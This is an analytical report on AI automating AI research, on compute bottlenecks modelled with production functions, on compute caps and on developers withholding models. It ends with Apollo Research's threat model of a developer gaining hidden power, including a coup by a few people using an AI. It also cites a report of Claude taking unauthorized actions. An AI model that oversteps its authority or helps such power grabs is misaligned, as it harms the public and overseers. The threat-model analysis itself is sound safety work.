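Anthropic published its own measures in *When AI builds itself* in June. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production. Claude's share was low before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold increase in code is informative, even though it doesn't mean eight times the progress. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, an engineer who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their output of code, however fast the coding became. So either AI has sped up much of the other half as well, or engineers now write code that they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

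Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose what to do next, which is closer to research taste. In November 2025 its best model picked a better next step than the human researcher in 51% of comparisons, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so in 64%. But choosing the next step in a session is easier than choosing a research programme, and Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

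METR similarly reported from its interviews that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### Google DeepMind's different account

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

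About a month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, DeepMind needs increasing research effort just to hold a steady pace. AI could be supplying much of that effort, and be a major factor in every new model, without speeding up progress. The benefit may also have grown between the period covered by the October report's data and the interview.

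Differences in measurement may explain much of the contrast with Anthropic. Each company has its own index, and a one-year trend depends on a handful of models. METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic was 1.1, and a company that found 1.1 in its own data could fairly call it no significant speed-up. A developer that had a slow 2025 will also seem to have accelerated more than one that didn't.

Researchers at one of the two companies may also get more from AI than those at the other, but the published figures can't establish this. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines of code that Claude wrote, while DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes that involved a person, and both could be true of the same company. DeepMind also measured itself, whereas METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic. Google's October report is weaker evidence than METR's assessment until an outside group gets similar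 access to Google.

### A faster developer or a longer lead

METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress with the company's own earlier rate, which doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from others. If Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast for a year while a rival kept to the old pace, Anthropic would gain about 11 months of old-pace progress on that rival. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index.

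So if Anthropic did gain 11 months on OpenAI, it must have started well behind or kept most of the gain in unreleased models. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI sped up too. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding consistent with what both companies have been saying. If both sped up, they may be gaining on developers without comparable AI researchers, but not much on each other.

Who benefits from the speed-up also depends on its cause. Rivals may be able to buy the help that Fable 5 gives Anthropic's researchers, but not the help from an unreleased model. Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent progress came simply because models had become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. Other developers use reinforcement learning too, so that part of the speed-up would give Anthropic little advantage.

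The redactions are weak evidence for the other side. If Anthropic is right that the missing details would speed up other developers, it knows something useful that they don't. But companies have other reasons to keep such details private, especially just before selling shares.

A doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop will keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep speeding up by itself. He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it later.

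## Whether automated research still depends on compute

An AI agent can propose a change to a training method in seconds, but testing it usually requires training one model with the change and one without. Larch, the invented developer, might have agents that propose a thousand changes a week but only enough chips to test thirty. If research always needs such tests, Pylon can slow Larch's self-improvement by withholding chips, however good the agents become. But Larch can keep pulling ahead with the chips it already has if enough thinking can replace testing.

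The two forecasts therefore disagree largely about the elasticity of substitution between research labour (people and AI agents) and *experiment compute*, the part of research compute used to run tests.

### Three cases of one formula

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *constant-elasticity production function*. If the inputs have equal weights, and today's labour L and experiment compute K both count as 1, the pace of software progress is

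Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), so σ is 0.5 when ρ is −1 and 1 when ρ is 0.

Suppose a developer keeps the same chips and adds labour without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). Research can then become at most 32 (2⁵) times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and at most twice as fast if ρ is −1. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model that Cotra used, which has no ceiling. The table shows the speed-up in each of these cases and in one more case, which comes from factories.

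| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in every column, so ρ is very hard to measure from ordinary experience. The results differ noticeably only when labour has grown tenfold or more.

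The ceiling also limits the pace of research at a given moment. As the easy ideas run out, each further gain takes more experiments, so a developer at the ceiling that gets no more chips will slow down again.

### The argument for a low ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that a software feedback loop would soon run short of compute. Nobody had a good estimate for AI research of ρ, which reflects how easily one input can replace another, so Epoch AI used estimates from other industries, where labour and equipment are often hard to substitute for each other. A 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.7 for American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that the loop would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

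In the Forethought paper, Tom Davidson calculates that with this ρ, research could never go faster than about six times today's speed. He was told that estimates of ρ from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. He thinks nearly all of these estimates are too pessimistic for AI research.

### Davidson's replies

In his first group of replies, Davidson questions whether the factory data apply to automated research. Economists estimated ρ from data in which the number of workers per machine varied by a factor of about two, but automated research might multiply labour by thousands. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as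 good as its best. If that guess is right, better researchers alone would speed up progress by slightly more than the maximum that the factory estimate implies, though a survey of eight people is weak evidence.

He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that companies first struggle to use a sudden influx of workers, then invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because Larch would also need chips to test a new way of doing research.

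The other replies are about experiments, and Davidson gives most of them more weight.

Larch could test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. If results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute also held for full-size models, Larch could run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-size test.

But small tests can understate the value of some of the best methods, such as the transformer, because these methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and its software level, A. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 5 to 10, capability rises from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until the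 developer gets more chips.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If chips became scarce, researchers would look for other methods.

**Better choice of experiments.** AI researchers could come up with better ideas, design tests that reveal more, and stop failing runs early. Suppose one in twenty of Larch's ideas works and it can test 100 a month, so it finds five improvements. If its agents could discard half the bad ideas without testing them, it would find about 9.5. If they could recognise every good idea in advance, it would find 100, or 20 times as many. Better selection can't provide more than that unless the ideas also improve, and reaching that limit would require much more judgement than current models have shown in choosing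 research directions.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so the formula gives a doubled pace for any value of ρ. The ceiling disappears because K is no longer fixed.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, such as those using 1% of a developer's compute. Larch can run only a hundred of those at a time, however efficient its software is. Davidson replies that, if this were right, software progress should have slowed over the previous ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet progress did not slow. This is a good reply to the claim that such experiments are indispensable,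 but a weaker one to the claim that they matter a lot, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same years and may have made up for having fewer experiments.

Developers can improve AI in ways that need few experiments, such as through better data or better software around the model. In the formula, the scarcest input limits progress, but a developer needs only one route on which compute isn't scarce. However, any one route may soon stop yielding gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs a model already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency.

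Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He admits that someone who expects a low ceiling could disagree with those researchers.

With ρ in that range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but become very important later. Multiplying labour by 100 makes research 6 to 10 times as fast, depending on ρ, while multiplying it by a million makes research 24 to 1,000 times as fast. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Davidson wasn't sure he and Epoch AI disagreed about the conclusion.

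### Four companies and two opposite answers

A few months later, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from AI companies instead of factory data. Its 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 cover headcount, wages, compute and the price of renting chips.

The method relies on how buyers respond to price changes. If a company shifts its budget towards an input that has become cheaper, it is using that input to replace the other. If it spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is becoming more expensive, it probably can't do without that input.

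Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Whitfill and Wu found that when the price of compute fell by 1% relative to wages, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes and there would be no ceiling.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute and got the opposite result. If the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models take 100 times as much compute to train, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, the companies were spending more on experiments even as their price rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.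 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

So the study's answer depends on whether researchers need computation in general or tests on models near the current size, which is also what Davidson and his imagined sceptic disagree about. The study's data can't show which they need. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company used research and training compute in the same 1:3 ratio every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Many of the wages are guesses based on job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

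Whitfill and Wu also show that the condition for the feedback loop to speed up depends on σ. The usual condition is that λ (the gain from extra research effort) is larger than β (how fast ideas get harder to find), but this applies only if σ is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) with equal weights, half of λ has to be larger than β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion. All three conditions assume that better software does not let the same compute run more experiments.

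### Experiments and educated guesses

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. That would be expensive, so a developer could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

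Estimates of how much automated research depends on compute are only educated guesses for now, and they differ widely. People who study AI companies have estimated how much faster staff would have to work for overall AI progress to double in pace. If software provides two thirds of that progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Each estimate then implies an exponent for labour, which would be 1 if compute didn't matter.

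| Who made the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress | Implied exponent for labour |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, METR | about 3.5 times | 0.73 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | about 5.3 times | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project, by Greenblatt's account | about 8 times | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, in its report on Mythos Preview | roughly 40 times | 0.25 |

Kwa gave his figure in a July 2026 note for METR. The other figures come from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt says he is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, and the company wrote that a doubling would take about ten times the speed-up it observed. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic may have meant a 40-fold speed-up as measured by its informal survey, which could correspond to a much smaller real speed-up.

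Greenblatt's own formula is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

He intends it only for changes smaller than about 30-fold, since a ceiling might appear beyond that. He also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, the gain was only 9% per point. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research output by 2.1, or about 5% per point. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

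### How much of the acceleration came from chips

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. In late November Tadepalli objected that METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers write and run four times as many tests, a sensible company will want about four times as many chips to run them.

In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying both labour and experiment compute by 4 makes progress 4 times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.87. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, labour provides 55% of the gain and compute 45%, and this split is the same for any multiple. Tadepalli applies the split to METR's 80%, so AI's share falls to 44%, compute gets 36%, and 20% remains unexplained.

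According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, his evidence includes an Anthropic researcher telling METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Tadepalli thinks METR saw no bottleneck ahead because Anthropic can add more compute for experiments.

If he is right, staff needed to speed up much less than Cotra calculated. Her figure of 6 to 9 times the labour assumed that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If compute grew in step with labour, 2.5 to 3 times the labour would be enough. That is close to the speed-up suggested by METR's test of Fable 5 on a fixed research task, and far below the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported.

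The main weakness, as Tadepalli points out, is that he assumes extra compute costs the same however much Anthropic adds. In practice Anthropic has to outbid other renters or take chips away from its customers. The more the price climbs, the less compute Anthropic will add, and the more of the acceleration must have come from AI. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%, which on his formula seems to mean 80% of what AI and compute contributed together. If the price rose that fast, a company whose researchers became 4 times as productive would buy only 1.5 times the compute, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be about 64%.

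A much smaller increase is enough to overturn his headline result that AI's share is below half. If the price rises by 15% with each doubling, AI's share returns to 50%, and if it rises by 30%, the share is about 54%. A rise of that size is plausible, since chip rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and Anthropic probably paid well above the market rate for Colossus.

The result also depends on the exponents. AI's share is 56% with a labour exponent of 0.7 and 24% with an exponent of 0.3. Tadepalli thinks a much larger labour exponent is implausible, because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, and they presumably spend most on what helps most.

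He also considers whether Anthropic couldn't move chips to research quickly enough. Barlark says he would be "shocked" if developers did not pay constant attention to how they allocate compute. But there may be less room to move chips than his calculation requires. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers compute of all kinds. If that total kept growing at its usual rate, compute for experiments could have grown faster than its past trend only by taking a larger share of the total, and a share that started at half can at most double. Anthropic did add chips unusually fast in 2026, so the total may also have grown faster than usual.

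Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments because nobody would have run them without it. But a rival or a compute owner cares about which part of the gain someone could have prevented by withholding chips.

### What compute owners could do with the brake

Automated researchers also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Once AI does all the research work, a developer that loses half its research chips loses half its researchers and half its experiments. The formula then gives half the pace of research for every value of ρ. A compute owner can therefore slow automated research even if that research has no ceiling.

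The value of ρ affects how much a developer will pay for more chips. Suppose Larch's agents provide 100 times the labour it used to have. If ρ is −1, doubling the experiment compute nearly doubles the pace of research, while doubling the labour again adds only 0.5%. Larch would then pay Pylon a very high price for chips, and much of the value of automated research would go to compute owners as rent. In the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling either input adds 41% to the pace of research, so Larch could spend its money on whichever was cheaper.

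Faster research also helps Larch recover from a cut in its compute. Suppose Pylon gives three months' notice that it will take back half the chips, and software efficiency used to triple each year. If a low ceiling limits research to twice the old pace, efficiency improves 1.7-fold during those months, and the remaining chips do about 87% as much as the full set did before. At eight times the old pace, efficiency improves ninefold, and the remaining chips do 4.5 times as much as the full set did. Larch would still fall behind a rival that kept its chips, but its research would not stop. This holds only if better software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more agents. If Larch needs tests near the size of its largest models, efficiency gains do not replace the missing chips, and Pylon's threat remains as strong as before.

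### Rules that cap research compute

Governments could also slow AI progress by limiting compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on research and training compute, according to Barlark, and Tadepalli argues that his result supports such rules. His estimates suggest that a cap would slow the acceleration without ending it. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and compute rises to match, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If a cap holds experiment compute to its old trend, progress still becomes 1.7 times as fast.

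A cap would also need to cover the compute that runs AI agents, because a developer could otherwise try to make up for lost experiments with more agents. If the cap halved only the compute for experiments, returning to the old pace of research would take twice the labour in the Cobb-Douglas case and 2.2 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour would raise research above its old pace. A cap on experiments alone therefore works best where a shortage of compute would have limited self-improvement anyway, and is easiest to get around where self-improvement could go furthest.

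A fixed number of chips would also support more research each year. If efficiency tripled in a year, regulators would have to cut a compute cap to a third of its level to keep effective compute constant. If efficiency improved eight times as fast, they would have to make the same cut about every six weeks.

A cap on research compute would be difficult to enforce because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day. Regulators would need to know how a developer uses its chips, not just how many it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company. Without that access, a developer under a cap would have a reason to label research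 as customer service.

A cap on research compute would hurt compute owners less than developers, because the owners could rent the freed chips to companies that run models for customers. Deployers would probably get cheaper access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. Developers too small to reach the cap, and those in countries that had not adopted it, could keep growing and catch up with the leader.

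## When developers keep their best models for internal use

A deployer can bargain over price, data or capacity only if someone is willing to sell it access to the model. The developer decides who may use each model it trains, and it can run research on chips that would otherwise have served customers.

### Delayed, selected and internal-only use

In a *delayed release*, a developer uses a model internally for some months before putting it on general sale. In a *selected release*, it lets only chosen organisations use the model. In *internal-only use*, it never offers the model to outside customers.

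*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few public examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, only for its own work on Instagram and Facebook.

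| | Who has access | What other customers know | What their threat to leave is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | At first only the developer | Often nothing until the release | Most of its usual value, since the developer will want their money later |
| Selected release | The developer and its chosen partners | Usually that the model exists, and perhaps some test results | Nothing for this model, because they have no purchase to cancel |
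| Internal-only use | Only the developer | Perhaps not even that the model exists | Something only if they still buy the developer's other models |

Until a developer releases a model, outsiders can't tell whether it is delaying the release or keeping the model for internal use only. Suppose Tiller, the invented bank, is about to sign a three-year contract with Larch and rebuild its agents around Larch's current model. If a much better model were coming in two months, Tiller would be better off waiting. Larch knows whether one is coming, but has a reason not to tell Tiller, which might then delay signing.

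A selected release also changes the balance between deployers. If Larch gives its best model to another bank, Tiller can't get the model by offering more money, because Larch chooses its partners on other grounds. The chosen bank isn't in a strong position either, since no one else sells the model and Larch can withdraw it.

### When a chip earns more in research

A customer's threat to leave works because the developer would lose money, but it fails if the developer has a more valuable use for the chips serving that customer.

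Suppose Larch rents 40,000 chips from Pylon at $2,500 a month each. Half of them serve customers and bring in $150 million a month, or $7,500 per chip, and the other half do research. Larch expects each month of progress at its current pace to add $267 million to its future profits. In Greenblatt's formula, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so adding 200 research chips (1% more) would speed up progress by about 0.45%. That would be worth $1.2 million a month, or $6,000 per added chip.

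Tiller pays $2 million a month and uses about 267 chips. If it left, Larch would lose $2 million in monthly sales but would use the chips for research worth $1.6 million, so Tiller has a little leverage. That leverage shrinks as AI agents make Larch's researchers more productive, because each research chip becomes more valuable.

| Productivity of Larch's researchers | Monthly value of one more research chip | Effect on Larch if Tiller leaves |
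|---|---|---|
| As before | $6,000 | Loses $0.4 million a month |
| 1.5 times | $7,500 | None |
| 2 times | $8,800 | Gains $0.3 million a month |
| 4 times | $12,900 | Gains $1.4 million a month |

Even if no customers leave, Larch may do better by selling less to them. If productivity doubles, its best choice is to move about 6,700 chips from customers to research, which cuts its sales to $100 million, just enough to pay the rent. If productivity quadruples, the formula implies that Larch should stop serving customers. Tadepalli argues that real developers likewise have a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI makes their researchers more productive.

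Selling a model can also help competitors, who may use it in their own research or train on its answers. Stix and colleagues think this could lead a developer in a winner-takes-all race to keep its best model off the market.

The example leaves out two things that help customers. Larch would drop its lowest-paying customers first, and the rest might then offer more, so it would stop moving chips sooner than the formula implies. More importantly, a chip that costs $2,500 and earns $7,500 is worth renting for either purpose, so if Pylon had chips to spare, Larch would rent more and keep Tiller. Customers lose leverage this way only while chips are scarce, when Pylon can also raise the rent and take much of the gain.

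### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing, citing the company's October filing, reports that most of this went to research and development and that less than a third, by one estimate, went to serving customers.

The customers' share was probably larger in 2025. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, so customers accounted for about 40% of the total. Epoch AI had to infer the customer figure from a reported profit margin, so the size of the fall since then is uncertain. At OpenAI, the customers' share seems to have risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after research had the larger share the year before.

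Anthropic has also published figures for one week in July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute, and safety work about 6%. If research used about two thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, AI-driven research used about 8% of the total.

The share is higher, at 26 percent, when Anthropic counts work instead of chips, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), which reports the figure from the same set of measurements. If both figures cover the same activity, the work that Claude leads needs less than half as much compute as the average piece of research. That would make sense if people still direct most of the large training runs.

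Internal use of AI has grown quickly at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI uses a far larger share of its research compute for internal AI coding than it did at the start of 2026.

Anthropic can move its chips between these uses fairly freely. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao says the company uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably to develop models, speed up its own staff and serve customers. In its summary of the interview, under the same title, Podcast Digest quotes him as saying that Anthropic always keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, although this can make customers harder to serve. The quotation doesn't fully support the summary's conclusion that Anthropic was limiting customers' use to protect research.

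Anthropic's accounts show how much revenue it may give up this way. Parekh puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If less than $3 billion of compute served customers, each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5.40. A dollar of compute moved to research would have to add at least that much to future income to make up for the lost revenue, assuming the affected customers pay the average price. Anthropic limited its customers' use that spring while research had most of the chips, so it may well value research that highly. But many of the limits fell on subscribers with flat monthly fees, who probably pay much less than average for the compute they use, so the limits may have cost Anthropic less revenue than the average suggests.

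### Rent, investors and shareholders

Larch's research will be valuable in the future, but Larch has to pay Pylon $100 million in rent every month. If Larch stopped serving customers with $600 million in the bank, the money would last less than six months, because it would also have to pay its staff.

Anthropic could last longer. Parekh reports that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September, so without revenue its savings would run out in less than two years, even before salaries. Google can also postpone part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which it certainly would if it stopped selling.

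Anthropic's investors have been funding a business with large sales, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. The company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Investors can also learn things about the models from customer sales that they couldn't easily learn if the company kept everything internal.

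Some investors will fund a developer that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company describes a safe superintelligence as its one goal and only product, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will very probably keep every system it builds before that one to itself. The company had raised about $3 billion by 2025, enough to pay for about two months of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026.

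Public shareholders will have little say in whether to withhold a model. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, each ordinary share carries one vote, but a company belonging to the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That would make it easier for them to defend withholding a profitable model. Shareholders who dislike the decision can sell their shares. If many did, Anthropic would raise less money from any new shares it issued, which matters because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

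A developer with bills like Anthropic's therefore seems unlikely to stop sales completely. Keeping the best model for research while selling an older, cheaper one is much easier. Tiller's payments would then help fund a model it can't buy. Tiller could still switch to a rival that sold a better model than Larch did, so competition limits how much Larch can hold back. If all the leading developers held back equally good models, Tiller would have no better model to switch to, even if the developers had made no agreement.

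### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders still learned a good deal about it. The British AI Security Institute tested it on simulated networks, and Anthropic cites METR's finding that it could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

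A company that wanted to protect its own software could read these results but not buy the model. Anthropic's researchers were already using it in their own work, so a release restricted for security reasons also gave Anthropic a research tool that its rivals couldn't buy. But the advantage was short-lived, at least in security, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well in the institute's tests.

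OpenAI has sometimes announced a model long before selling anything like it. In July 2025 it said an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Customers knew the model existed but couldn't test it on their own work or find out what it would cost. Such an announcement can also weaken customers' threat to leave, because some will stay to wait for the better model.

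By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and releasing others more slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which adds that "neither is stopping".

The stated reasons in these cases have mostly been safety and security, so the cases aren't good evidence that developers already withhold models because using them for research is more profitable than selling access. Customers who are turned away lose the same access whatever the reason.

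### Anthropic's pause and the 14-day wait

In October Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that, apart from letting outside evaluators in, the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Five weeks later Anthropic took some steps by itself, and Lotz (2026) covers the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

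The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to selected partners and its own staff. Separately, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. If the filters took three months to fix, Anthropic's researchers could use a new model for this research for eleven weeks before ordinary customers got it.

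The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days of progress, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. On METR's fixed research task, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, which translates to about 1.4 times as much progress under Greenblatt's formula. If a new model brought a similar speedup over the previous one, each 14-day wait would set Anthropic back by about four days.

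Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that self-improving AI might go through six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, or about three and a half weeks of lost progress by the calculation above.

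Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but too small a one. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference.

Neither measure gives customers more leverage. The 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research, but deployers can't use it during that time either. The pause on general release does put Anthropic's revenue at risk if OpenAI and Google keep releasing better models, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to fix the filters quickly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

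### Apollo's argument about power gained unseen

Stix and colleagues worry that a developer could become very powerful before anyone outside noticed. They describe a developer that uses its best AI to do AI research, hands that research over to each new system in turn, and sells none of them. Outsiders usually notice progress when they use a new model or see a company building more data centres. They would see neither if the developer kept its models to itself and the gains came almost entirely from better software on existing chips.

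They give an example in which software efficiency improves ninefold a year instead of threefold, so a year's progress takes six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but by METR's measure it is a doubling. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice as fast as before, so the speed in the example no longer looks far-fetched.

The paper then discusses what could restrain such a company. Regulators might be too slow to investigate it. Its human staff would have less bargaining power, because a workforce of mostly AI systems would not strike. The company could use its AI workers to enter other industries and outcompete firms that rely on people. Customers should be added to this list, because a company that no longer needs their money can ignore their objections.

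The report then describes two routes to political power. A government might come to depend on the company's AI for intelligence or military planning, shifting power to the company without anyone having planned it. Or a few people with access to the best system might use it to seize power deliberately. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. An executive with a few trusted researchers and a very capable AI system might need far fewer.

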